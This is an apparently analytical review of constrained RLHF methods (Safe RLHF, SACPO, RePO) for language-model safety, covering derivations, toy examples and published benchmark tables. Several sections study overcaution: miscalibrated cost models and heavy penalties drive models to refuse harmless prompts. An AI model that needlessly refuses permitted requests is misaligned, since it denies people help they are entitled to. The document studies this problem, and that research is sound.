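Three of the four responses in the example have negative costs, which rectification sets to zero. Only compliance with the harmful prompt still has a nonzero cost, which is 4. The probability of compliance with that prompt is σ(3 − 4λ), while the probability of answering the benign prompt is σ(2), or 88%, for any value of λ.

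| Limit | Compliance on harmful prompt | Refusals on benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 12% |
| Average over both prompts at most 0 | 79% | 35% |
| Average for each prompt at most 0 | 33% | 12% |
| Rectified penalty, λ = 1 | 27% | 12% |
| Rectified penalty, λ = 2 | 0.7% | 12% |
| Every response at most 0 | 0% | 12% |

The rectified penalty reduces harmful compliance to 0.7% without adding any benign refusals, whereas an average limit tight enough to achieve the same reduction raised the benign refusal rate to 99%. Under the average limit, each benign refusal earned a 5-point bonus for being safer than an answer that was already safe. Rectification removes this bonus by setting all values below zero to zero.

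It also removes a bonus that encouraged the model to refuse the harmful prompt. Refusing used to earn 2 points for its cost of −2, on top of avoiding the 4 points for compliance. Without this bonus, the penalty needs a higher weight to have the same effect. Refusal becomes the more likely response only when λ exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary multiplier. The higher weight does no harm on the benign prompt as long as the cost model scores the helpful answer as safe.

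If a cost model assigned the same negative cost to refusals and good answers to harmless questions, there would be no bonus for rectification to remove, so rectification would bring no advantage in this comparison.

### Why a trained model cannot satisfy the constraint exactly

A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every response up to the length limit, has some probability. If even one possible response to one training prompt has a positive cost, the model violates the every-response constraint. The inner maximum in Theorem 1 is then infinite for any choice of parameters, and the min-max problem has no finite solution. This conclusion is deduced from how language models compute probabilities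 and is not a result from the paper, although Peng and colleagues aim for safety on "nearly all" prompt-response pairs. Some systems set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero when they generate text, but this removes responses because they are rare, whether or not they are harmful.

What training can do is make violations rare, and Kim and colleagues work out how large a penalty this takes. They analyse a flat charge, P, on every unsafe response, regardless of how unsafe it is. Suppose that rewards lie between R_min and R_max and that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. Then the probability of an unsafe response is at most ε if

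P ≥ (R_max − R_min) + β·log((1−δ)/δ) + β·log((1−ε)/ε)

The penalty P must outweigh any reward advantage of unsafe responses, make up for a reference model that rarely responds safely, and push the remaining probability of an unsafe response below ε. For the harmful prompt in the example, the reward range is 3 and δ is one-half. A penalty of 7.6 reduces compliance to 1%, and 16.8 reduces it to one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction requires raising the penalty by about 2.3β. As P goes to infinity, the solution converges to the exact policy with the unsafe responses deleted.

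Unlike this flat penalty, the rectified penalty is proportional to the cost. If complying has a cost of 4, λ = 1.9 gives a penalty of 7.6. A response with the same reward but a cost of 0.1 would need λ = 76 for the same penalty. No single λ is large enough for every possible cost, and training will tend to take longest to remove responses that the cost model scores just above zero. Some of these will be only mildly harmful, and others will be safe responses with slightly wrong scores.

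### When the cost model scores a safe answer as unsafe

Adding 5 to both benign costs and subtracting 5 from both harmful costs makes no difference under an average limit, but it reverses the result under the rectified penalty. The benign answer now costs 4 and harmful compliance costs −1, so at λ = 2 the model answers the benign prompt 0.2% of the time and complies with the harmful one 95% of the time. The every-response constraint therefore works only if the cost model sets zero correctly for each prompt.

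A much smaller error is enough to bring back needless refusals. Suppose the cost model scores the helpful answer to the benign prompt at +1 instead of −1 and scores everything else correctly. The probability of that answer then becomes σ(2 − λ).

| λ | Compliance on harmful prompt | Benign refusals, answer scored −1 | Benign refusals, answer scored +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 27% |
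| 2 | 0.7% | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 12% | 95% |

The same error also affects an average limit, but less as training goes on. With the answer scored at +1, the average constraint raises benign refusals from 35% to 52% and stops there, because the multiplier settles once the average reaches zero. Under the rectified penalty, λ keeps rising as long as the model gives the answer that the cost model wrongly counts as a violation.

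The error also makes λ grow faster. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the policy adjusts fully after each update, then with correct scores λ takes about 190 updates to rise from 1 to 2 and some 10,000 more to reach 3, because harmful compliance has become too rare to add much. With the false positive, λ rises from 2 to 5 in about 440 updates. Almost all of that increase comes from a harmless answer and adds practically no safety on the harmful prompt, and a cap on λ only limits the damage.

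*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives evidence that the cost model from Safe RLHF makes errors of this kind. In one test, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response is that this is impossible without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model rated this response unsafe, along with a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The paper's explanation is that the cost model reacts more to alarming words than to what a response means.

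In the same paper, human experts confirmed at least 714 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, 86 of them correctly, so it must have rated at least 628 safe responses as unsafe. On XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, the cost model identified 18 appropriate answers, compared with 221 counted by people, and 14 appropriate refusals, compared with 179. Mistakes about refusals are a particular problem when every response must be safe. Kim and colleagues assume that every prompt has some safe response, which they consider a mild assumption because a model can always refuse. But if the cost model scores the refusal as unsafe too, the language model may have no permitted response.

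These error rates are hard to reconcile with two other results. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of Beaver-v1.0's responses as safe, and Dai and colleagues reported that their cost model was at least about 85% accurate. The prompts in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* include role-play and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), so the cost model may do much worse on unfamiliar material. The teams may also have applied it differently. The researchers who ran the test were proposing a rival cost model, and an independent repetition would be stronger evidence than either set of figures.

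*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also attributes the cost model's errors on safe responses to how the model learns. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so learning to rank one safe response above another could push the worse one's score above zero. This argument seems to assume that each label enters the loss once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes both responses' labels, so there are always twice as many label terms as ranking terms. If all five responses are safe and the scores can take any value, no score is above zero at the minimum of that loss. A more likely cause is sensitivity to keywords or too few training examples of harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

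False negatives are no easier to fix. If the cost model scored harmful compliance at −1, the rectified penalty would be zero and the language model would comply 95% of the time at any λ. A developer could guard against such errors by requiring a margin, for example that every cost be at most −2. But the correctly scored benign answer, at −1, would then be one point over the limit, and benign refusals would rise to 50% at λ = 2, just as they did with the false positive.

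## How the rectified policy gradient is computed

Peng and colleagues train a model toward the every-response constraint with an algorithm called Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). For a given λ, RePO estimates the gradient of the rectified objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves the objective fastest. It computes the estimate from batches of sampled responses, using PPO and two critics as Safe RLHF does. The published estimate differs from the true gradient in several ways, and the differences are largest for prompts that the model almost always answers unsafely.

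### One round of training

In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score every finished response. RePO spreads these two scores over the tokens:

r_h = R(x,y)·1[h = H] − β·log(π(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h))

c_h = C(x,y)·1[h = H] + β·log(π(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h))

Here a_h is the token at position h, s_h is the prompt followed by all the tokens before a_h, and H is the last position. The indicator 1[h = H] equals one at the last token and zero elsewhere, so the scores are added only at the last token, while the KL penalty has a separate term for each token.

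RePO uses the two critics to turn these signals into a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each token. It then computes PPO's clipped objective twice for each response, once with the reward advantages (L_r) and once with the cost advantages (L_c).

Next, RePO sorts the responses by their cost scores. Those with C ≤ 0 form the safe subset and those with C > 0 the unsafe subset. The objective for the whole batch is

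L = (1/n)·[Σ_safe L_r + Σ_unsafe (L_r − λ·L_c)/(1 + λ)]

where n is the number of responses. On a safe response the model learns only to be more helpful, and on an unsafe one it learns from a weighted mix of reward and cost. As in Safe RLHF, dividing by 1 + λ stops the weight of the KL penalty from changing with λ, so it is β in both subsets.

After computing this objective, RePO updates the policy and then the rectified penalty weight:

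λ_{t+1} = min(λ_max, λ_t + α·(1/n)·Σ {C(x,y)}+)

Finally, the algorithm updates the critics. It trains each one to reduce the squared difference between its prediction at one token and that token's signal plus the discounted prediction at the next token. Both critics learn from the whole batch. The cost critic learns from the raw cost scores, including the negative ones, even though the policy's objective leaves out the cost of safe responses.

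Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, on eight A100 graphics processors. They used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Range of λ | 1 to 15 |
| Step size for λ (α) | 0.1 |
| Reward scale | 0.1 |
| Cost scale | 1.0 |
| KL weight (β) | 0.05 |
| Cost threshold | 0 |
| Learning rate, policy and critics | 0.000005 |
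| Longest response | 512 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 1.2 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.5 |
| Passes over the prompts | 1 |

Multiplying rewards by 0.1 without scaling costs means that, on an unsafe response, one point of cost offsets ten points of reward even at λ = 1. Sampling at a temperature above 1 also affects what the model learns, because it makes unlikely tokens more likely. The policy then produces more varied responses in training, including some unsafe ones it would otherwise rarely give.

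### A batch of four responses

Suppose a batch contains four responses with costs of −8, −3, +1 and +6, and λ is 1. The weights below leave out the reward scale.

| Cost | Subset | Rectified cost | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | Safe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | Safe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | Unsafe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +6 | Unsafe | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average cost is −1, so an ordinary Lagrange multiplier would fall. Under the additive rule with a step size of 0.1, it would go from 1 to 0.9. Training would then penalize cost less, even though half of the responses are unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which rectifies the average instead of each response, would apply no cost penalty to this batch.

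The average rectified cost is (0 + 0 + 1 + 6)/4 = 1.75. RePO multiplies this by 0.1 and adds the result to λ, which rises from 1 to 1.175. In the next round, the weights on an unsafe response become 0.46 for reward and 0.54 for cost. The −8 does not affect λ, which would rise by the same amount if that response had scored −1 or −100.

If every batch looked like this one, λ would reach its cap of 15 after 80 rounds. It could reach the cap sooner in training on Alpaca-7B, whose average cost on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set was 6.24 before training. The average rectified cost can't be lower than the ordinary average, so if training batches started at a similar level and did not improve, λ would gain at least 0.62 per round and reach the cap within 23 rounds. From then on, λ would stay at 15 and RePO would apply a fixed penalty to rectified cost.

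### Why the batch is split

PPO learns from advantages, and the sign of a cost advantage shows only whether a response was more or less harmful than the critic predicted, not whether it is safe. Peng and colleagues therefore reject the obvious way to rectify PPO, which is to replace negative cost advantages with zero.

Suppose the critic had predicted a cost of −6 for the response that scored −3. The advantage would be +3, and a rectified advantage would penalise the response although it is safe. If the critic had predicted +4 for the response that scored +1, the advantage would be −3, and rectification would remove the penalty on an unsafe response. Sorting by the cost score itself avoids both mistakes, because the critic's predictions then don't affect which responses count as unsafe.

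The critic still affects updates within the unsafe subset. The response that scored +1 goes into that subset, but its advantage is still −3. The objective subtracts λ times the cost term, so a negative advantage counts in the response's favor. Taken alone, the cost term would therefore make this unsafe response more likely.

### How strong the penalty can become

Theorem 1, which turns the every-response constraint into a penalty, relies on a λ that can grow without limit. Peng and colleagues cap λ because a very large value could make the model overcautious and less helpful. The cap would reduce safety only slightly if training found the best policy for the penalised objective.

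*Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a theorem that suggests how to estimate the effect of a finite penalty weight λ. For a penalty on average cost and rewards between −R_max and R_max, it states that the average cost exceeds its limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε. But two rewards in that range can differ by 2R_max, so without further assumptions λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

The same kind of argument works for rectified cost. Compare the best policy at a given λ with the reference model after removing all its unsafe responses. The safe-only model pays no cost penalty, so any violations by the best policy must pay for themselves through a higher reward or a smaller KL penalty. This gives

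E[{C}+] ≤ (ρ + β·log(1/δ))/λ

where ρ is the range of the scaled rewards and δ is the lowest total probability that the reference model gives to safe responses on any prompt. Take a reward range of 10 points, which the reward scale reduces to 1, and let δ be one-tenth. At β = 0.05 and λ = 15, the average rectified cost is then at most about 0.07.

RePO does not optimise that objective, though, because it divides the terms for unsafe responses by 1 + λ. Dividing the whole batch would only shorten each step without changing its direction. RePO leaves the safe responses undivided, so the division changes the balance between the two subsets. With the reward scale included, the weights are:

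| λ | Reward, safe response | Reward, unsafe response | Cost, unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.94 |
| No cap, λ very large | 0.1 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

λ can grow fifteenfold during training, but the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), doesn't even double. What falls sharply is the weight on the reward of unsafe responses, which drops to an eighth of its starting value. A rising λ therefore works mainly by making the model ignore how helpful an unsafe response is.

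The division keeps updates from growing with λ, which helps keep training stable, but it removes the unlimited penalty that the theorem requires. However large λ becomes, a cost of 0.1 never counts for more than 0.1, which is as much as one point of reward on a safe response. Removing the cap would change little, because the weight on cost is already 94% of its maximum at λ = 15.

The clip in PPO causes a smaller discrepancy. PPO takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms, which is cautious when training tries to raise the quantity. Peng and colleagues print the same formula for cost but then subtract it, so taking the lower term is no longer cautious. If a token has a positive cost advantage, training should make it less likely. PPO is meant to stop once the token's probability has fallen by the permitted fraction, but the printed formula keeps pushing it down. If the probability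 has instead risen by more than that fraction, the formula gives no correction. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping would avoid the problem, and an implementation could do this instead of following the printed formula.

### What the critic's baseline leaves behind

Subtracting a critic's prediction from a score normally makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. A prediction used in this way is called a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard proof. If the baseline V(x) depends only on the prompt, its contribution to the gradient is

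Σ_y π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x)·V(x) = V(x)·Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = V(x)·∇1 = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The first step uses the fact that π·∇log π equals ∇π. The sum then vanishes because the probabilities always add up to one, so their total can't change.

RePO uses the cost baseline only on unsafe responses, and this breaks the proof. The derivation that follows is an independent analysis of the published formulas and not a result from Peng and colleagues. It treats the whole response as a single choice and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also assumes that the cost critic has learned the true average cost for each prompt, V(x). Let U(x,y) be one for an unsafe response and zero for a safe one. Leaving aside the factor −λ/(1 + λ), the cost part of the update for one prompt is

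Σ_y π(y|x)·U(x,y)·[C(x,y) − V(x)]·∇log π(y|x)

= Σ_y U(x,y)·C(x,y)·∇π(y|x) − V(x)·Σ_y U(x,y)·∇π(y|x)

= ∇E[{C(x,y)}+] − V(x)·∇P(unsafe|x)

The first term is the gradient of expected rectified cost, because U·C equals {C}+. The second is left over from the baseline and doesn't vanish, because the probabilities of the unsafe responses alone don't add up to a fixed number. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) explains more generally that a baseline that depends on the chosen action can bias the gradient, because it can't be factored out of the sum over actions. The critic's prediction depends only on the prompt, but RePO applies or drops it according to the response, so the resulting baseline depends on the response, which is the action here.

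In effect, an unsafe response receives a penalty proportional to C − V(x) instead of C, while safe responses still receive none. If a prompt usually gets very safe responses, V(x) is negative and the penalty is larger than under the rectified objective. At V(x) = −10, a response with a cost of 1 is penalized as if its cost were 11. The penalty shrinks when V(x) is positive, as it is for prompts that usually get unsafe responses, and it can turn into a bonus. At V(x) = 5, a response with a cost of 2 is treated as if its cost were −3.

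For the harmful prompt in the running example, compliance has a cost of 4 and refusal a cost of −2. The effective penalty on compliance then depends on how often the model complies:

| Compliance | Critic's prediction | Effective cost of compliance | Cost in the rectified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 33% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | −1.7 | 5.7 | 4 |

The pressure is weakest where the model behaves worst and grows as the model improves. If every response to a prompt is unsafe, the leftover term is zero because the probability of an unsafe response stays at one. The update can then only favour milder violations over serious ones.

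The reward critic adds to the difficulty. A rare refusal of the harmful prompt goes into the safe subset, where its low cost earns no credit. Its reward, however, is lower than the critic expected, so the update makes refusal less likely. Whether training moves toward compliance or refusal depends on how this compares with the penalty on compliant answers. If the model complies a share p of the time, and the reward scale reduces compliance's lead from 3 points to 0.3, the net push toward compliance is proportional to

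0.3·[p + (1 − p)/(1 + λ)] − 6·(1 − p)·λ/(1 + λ)

This is positive, so the update reinforces compliance, when p is above about 90% at λ = 1 or above about 95% at λ = 15. The rectified objective would always favour refusal here, because the penalty of 4λ is far larger than 0.3. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier of 1 would also favour refusal, because a rare refusal's low cost counts in its favour under an average constraint.

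These thresholds come from invented scores and a simplified model of training. In a real run, one network handles all prompts, so a model that learns to refuse some harmful requests will probably refuse similar ones too, including some it used to answer almost every time. The critics also start out inaccurate. When a response has many tokens, the critic makes a new prediction at each one, and each prediction leaves its own term, multiplied by that token's effect on the chance of an unsafe ending. Still, the calculation gives a reason to check separately, after training, the prompts for which the starting model almost never produced a safe response.

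On harmless prompts, rectification still removes the bonus for refusing as long as every response has a cost of zero or less, because the unsafe subset is then empty and the leftover term is zero. This fails if the cost model wrongly scores the helpful answer as unsafe. Suppose again that the helpful answer to the benign prompt scores +1 and the refusal −6. If the model answers a share p of the time, the critic predicts 7p − 6, and the effective cost of answering is 7·(1 − p). That is 3.5 when p is 50% and 6.3 when p is 10%, although the rectified cost is only 1. The effective cost is higher because subtracting the critic's prediction restores the credit for the refusal's very low score. A slightly wrong cost score can therefore produce more needless refusals than the rectified objective would at the same weight on cost.

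### A baseline that would cancel

One remedy is to rectify the cost before training the cost critic on it. The critic would then learn the average of {C}+, and every response, safe or unsafe, would receive the advantage {C}+ minus that average. The baseline would cancel as in the standard proof. A rare refusal of the harmful prompt would also be reinforced, because its rectified cost is well below the average. The objection to rectifying advantages does not apply, because this method rectifies the cost score, whose zero separates safe from unsafe responses.

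A developer could also do without a cost critic by sampling several responses to each prompt. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that each response's baseline can be calculated from the others because the responses are independent given the prompt. If the four responses in the worked batch all answered the same prompt, their rectified costs would be 0, 0, 1 and 6. The average of the other three is 2.33 for each safe response, 2 for the mild violation and 0.33 for the serious one. The advantages are therefore −2.33, −2.33, −1 and +5.67, with lower being better. The mild violation still scores better than average, but worse than both safe responses.

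Using the average of all four responses, including the one under evaluation, as the baseline gives −1.75, −1.75, −0.75 and +4.25. These are three-quarters of the values from leaving that response out, so the update has the same direction and a higher learning rate makes up the difference in size.

Either remedy would remove the leftover cost term, but the balance between safe and unsafe responses would still depend on whether RePO kept dividing only the unsafe ones by 1 + λ. A more faithful gradient also may not produce a safer model. The published version penalizes rare violations more heavily on prompts that usually get safe responses, and this may account for part of its effect. Distinguishing the contribution of this extra penalty from that of rectification would require training runs that change only the critic.

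## Training runs that compare the two kinds of limit

Peng and colleagues tested RePO against two methods that limit only average harm. The RePO models gave fewer unsafe responses on nearly every set of test prompts, as measured by both the cost model and GPT-4o. But the runs differed in more than the kind of limit, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from rectification.

### Unsafe responses during training

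The most direct comparison comes from training logs. Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts based on how safely Alpaca-7B, the starting model, already responded to them. On average, its responses were unsafe on the first set, close to zero cost on the second, and safe on the third. They trained it on each set with Safe RLHF and with RePO, running each combination with five random seeds. For each batch of 128 responses, they recorded the average cost and the number of responses with a cost above zero.

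In the last steps of training, only a few responses per batch were still unsafe under RePO, compared with about a third (roughly 43 of 128) under Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues give these figures for the runs in general, not for each set.

If the average cost under Safe RLHF was near zero at the end, the costs of the unsafe responses were on average twice as far above zero as those of the safe responses were below it. The third set of prompts is the most informative because the average constraint already holds there before training starts, so there is no violation to raise the Lagrange multiplier.

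The first version of the paper also reports that, under Safe RLHF, the number of unsafe responses rose once the average met the limit. Peng and colleagues called this a "safety delusion", in which training shifts to raising the reward because the limit appears to have been met. A falling multiplier should cause this shift.

The logs are good evidence that compensation can happen in real training, but weaker evidence about how unsafe a well-tuned Safe RLHF model has to be. Beaver-v1.0, the released Safe RLHF model, gave unsafe responses to only about 9% of test prompts, far fewer than a third. Part of the difference may come from the high sampling temperature used in the RePO runs. The prompts also differed, and the published settings cover Safe RLHF on a Llama model but not on Alpaca-7B. The count of unsafe responses relies on the same cost model that guided training.

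### SACPO

Besides Safe RLHF, the comparison of finished models includes SACPO, which also limits average harm but does not use reinforcement learning. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, begin with the closed-form policy for an average limit. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, they can split the formula in two:

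π_μ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) · exp(−μC(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and safety second. The first step applies DPO to helpfulness comparisons with a KL weight of β. The second step takes the resulting model as its new reference model and applies DPO to harmlessness comparisons with a weight of β/μ. In theory the order makes no difference. In practice Wachi and colleagues found that it sometimes did, especially at a low value of β/μ.

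SACPO keeps the multiplier fixed during training. Wachi and colleagues considered adjusting it impractical because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and repeated training is slow. They instead trained models at several values of β/μ and compared the results. They also tried averaging the weights of a model trained only for helpfulness with those of a model trained with a large multiplier, which gives a range of compromises between helpfulness and safety without further training. In either case, the finished model meets the average limit only if the developer picks a suitable setting.

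Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on Alpaca-7B with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to draw unsafe answers. The versions that used DPO for the safety step after training for helpfulness did better than Safe RLHF on both measures.

### Scores from the reward and cost models

For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues trained a RePO model and compared it with the Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had released. For Llama 3.2-3B, they first trained the base model to follow instructions and then trained all three models themselves. Every model answered the prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and the Safe RLHF reward and cost models scored the answers. The safety rate in this table is the share of answers with a cost of zero or less.

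| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% |
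| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% |

RePO had the highest safety rate with both starting models. Compared with Safe RLHF, it reduced the share of unsafe responses from 9.4% to 3.9% for Alpaca and from 23.3% to 8.5% for Llama. It was also the only method that raised the average reward with both starting models. (The average cost of −6.92 belongs to Safe RLHF on Llama. SACPO's on Alpaca was lower, at −8.32.)

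SACPO's result on Llama is weak evidence about average limits, because the model did not satisfy one. Its average cost was 4.12, well above zero. The choice of β may partly explain this. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 and β/μ = 0.0125 and described these as Wachi and colleagues' settings, but Wachi and colleagues give β = 0.1 for models that train for helpfulness first. In the formula above, halving β while keeping β/μ the same doubles the weight on reward, from 10 to 20, and leaves the weight on cost at 80. That change favors helpfulness, which is consistent with the model's large gain in reward and its poor safety.

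The scoring method also puts SACPO at a disadvantage. Safe RLHF and RePO trained against the same cost model that later graded them, so they could learn how it scores responses, including its mistakes. SACPO learned directly from people's comparisons, so its lower safety rate could partly reflect differences between their judgments and the cost model's scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested SACPO on its own set of prompts and reports a similar rate, with 922 of 1,172 responses (79%) safe.

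Peng and colleagues also report a single result without error bars for each finished model, although they used five seeds for the training logs. Two RePO runs with different seeds might differ by a point or two in safety rate, which would matter more for the Alpaca comparison than for the Llama one.

### Comparing models with similar average costs

The clearest test of a per-response limit would compare RePO with an average-constrained model at the same average cost. Peng and colleagues did not run that test, and RePO had the lower average cost with both starting models.

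One pair of their runs had nearly the same average cost and nearly the same safety rate, though the two runs started from different models. RePO on Llama had an average cost of −12.43 and a safety rate of 91.46%, and Safe RLHF on Alpaca had −12.50 and 90.58%.

The other models follow the same pattern. A straight line fitted to the six models that did not use RePO shows the safety rate rising by about 2.4 percentage points for each point that the average cost falls. The line predicts safety rates of 93.9% for RePO on Alpaca and 90.5% on Llama. The actual rates were 2.1 and 0.9 points higher, but the line's largest error among the other six models was 3.1 points. Average cost was therefore a good guide to the share of unsafe responses in this group of models, and RePO did not clearly depart from the pattern. However, six points give only a rough fit, and the trend cannot stay straight all the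 way to 100%, so RePO's advantage at a given average cost could be somewhat larger than these differences.

However, the average could be lower because RePO removed unsafe responses. Before training, 56% of Alpaca's responses were unsafe and its average cost was 6.24, so the unsafe responses must have averaged more than 11. If the unsafe responses left after training averaged 12, the safe responses would have averaged about −15 under both Safe RLHF and RePO. The whole difference in average cost would then come from RePO having fewer unsafe responses, which is what a limit on every response should achieve.

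The same assumption leads to a different conclusion for Llama, where safe responses would have averaged about −12.7 under Safe RLHF and −14.7 under RePO. RePO therefore probably made Llama's responses safer in general, including many that were already safe. Rectification does not reward making safe responses safer, so something else about the training may have contributed.

The average cost of both Safe RLHF models was also far below the limit of zero. If the limit alone had been keeping harm down, the multiplier should have fallen and let the average cost rise again. For Llama, Peng and colleagues list a range of 1 to 80 for the multiplier. If 1 was the minimum throughout training and not only the starting value, cost kept at least half of the total weight even after the model had met its limit. The model would then have trained under a fixed penalty for part of the run, which is stricter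 than an average constraint.

### GPT-4o as a second judge

To check that the improvement was not just an artifact of the cost model, Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to score each response from 0 to 10, and counted responses scoring above 5 as safe. They used 100 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and four sets from Bianchi and colleagues: 100 prompts on physical safety, 178 on hateful speech, 40 on controversial topics and 100 malicious instructions.

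| Starting model | Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Physical safety | Hateful speech | Controversial topics | Malicious instructions | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 48.0% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 81.0% | 22.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 69.0% | 33.0% | 63.5% | 80.5% | 61.2% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 94.0% | 49.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 72.03% |
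| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 37.0% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 73.0% | 24.0% | 42.6% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 35.0% | 11.0% | 25.9% | 47.4% | 18.6% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 86.0% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 68.60% |

The GPT-4o evaluation is the strongest evidence that RePO's improvement is real, because GPT-4o had no part in training and the four extra prompt sets come from a different source than the training prompts. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on those four sets because they thought it might be inaccurate there. RePO beat Safe RLHF on every set with both starting models. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca, the gap was 13 points according to GPT-4o, compared with 5.5 points according to the cost model on the full test set.

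SACPO had a higher safety rate than RePO on one set, the controversial topics with Alpaca, at 80.5% against 67.5%. The set has 40 prompts, so a rate of exactly 80.5% is impossible, and the overall total suggests that SACPO gave 32 safe answers to RePO's 27. That difference could easily be due to chance. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these prompts directly, it preferred RePO's 42.5% of the time and SACPO's 22.5%, with the rest tied. RePO's lead on hateful speech, 66.7% to 63.5%, is also too small to mean much.

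The two judges rank the average-constrained methods differently on safety. The cost model rated the released Safe RLHF model well above SACPO, and so did GPT-4o on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Over all five prompt sets, however, GPT-4o rated SACPO higher, mainly because SACPO answered prompts about hateful speech better. The size of RePO's lead therefore depends on which baseline and prompts are used for the comparison.

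None of the methods did well on the physical safety prompts, which ask for help with something dangerous as if it were sensible. One asks for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. RePO's models responded safely to 49% of these prompts, more than double Safe RLHF's rate. A limit on every response applies only to the training prompts, and only to harms that the cost model detects.

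GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. Pooling the five sets gives these totals for RePO.

| Starting model | Opponent | RePO preferred | Opponent preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Starting model | 67.6% | 7.9% | 24.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 48.6% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 57.0% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Starting model | 65.3% | 9.5% | 25.2% |
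| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 44.0% | 23.1% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 76.2% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

RePO's lead over Safe RLHF was smaller for Llama, and it had no lead on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. There, GPT-4o preferred each model's response 42% of the time, even though it had rated 86% of RePO's responses as safe and only 73% of Safe RLHF's. It may have preferred some of Safe RLHF's responses for reasons other than safety.

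One of the published win rates is probably a mistake. In the main results, Peng and colleagues report that Safe RLHF on Llama won 43.99% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 23.06%. Pooling the five sets gives exactly the same percentages for RePO against Safe RLHF, with 227 wins and 119 losses in 516 comparisons. This looks like a copying error, which would leave Safe RLHF's record against the Llama starting model unknown. It does not affect the safety rates or RePO's own results.

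### Other differences between the runs

Peng and colleagues call the comparison with Safe RLHF an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to measure its effect, because they consider rectification the main difference between the two algorithms. But RePO makes several changes, any of which could affect safety. It ignores the cost scores of safe responses, never lowers the penalty weight, and scales down the signal from unsafe responses but not from safe ones. A Safe RLHF run whose penalty weight could not fall, for example, would also penalise harm more heavily.

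The training settings also differed. For Alpaca, Dai and colleagues trained the released Safe RLHF model with a KL weight of 0.1, while RePO used 0.05, which left it freer to move away from the starting model. The teams that released the two baselines did not tune them for this comparison.

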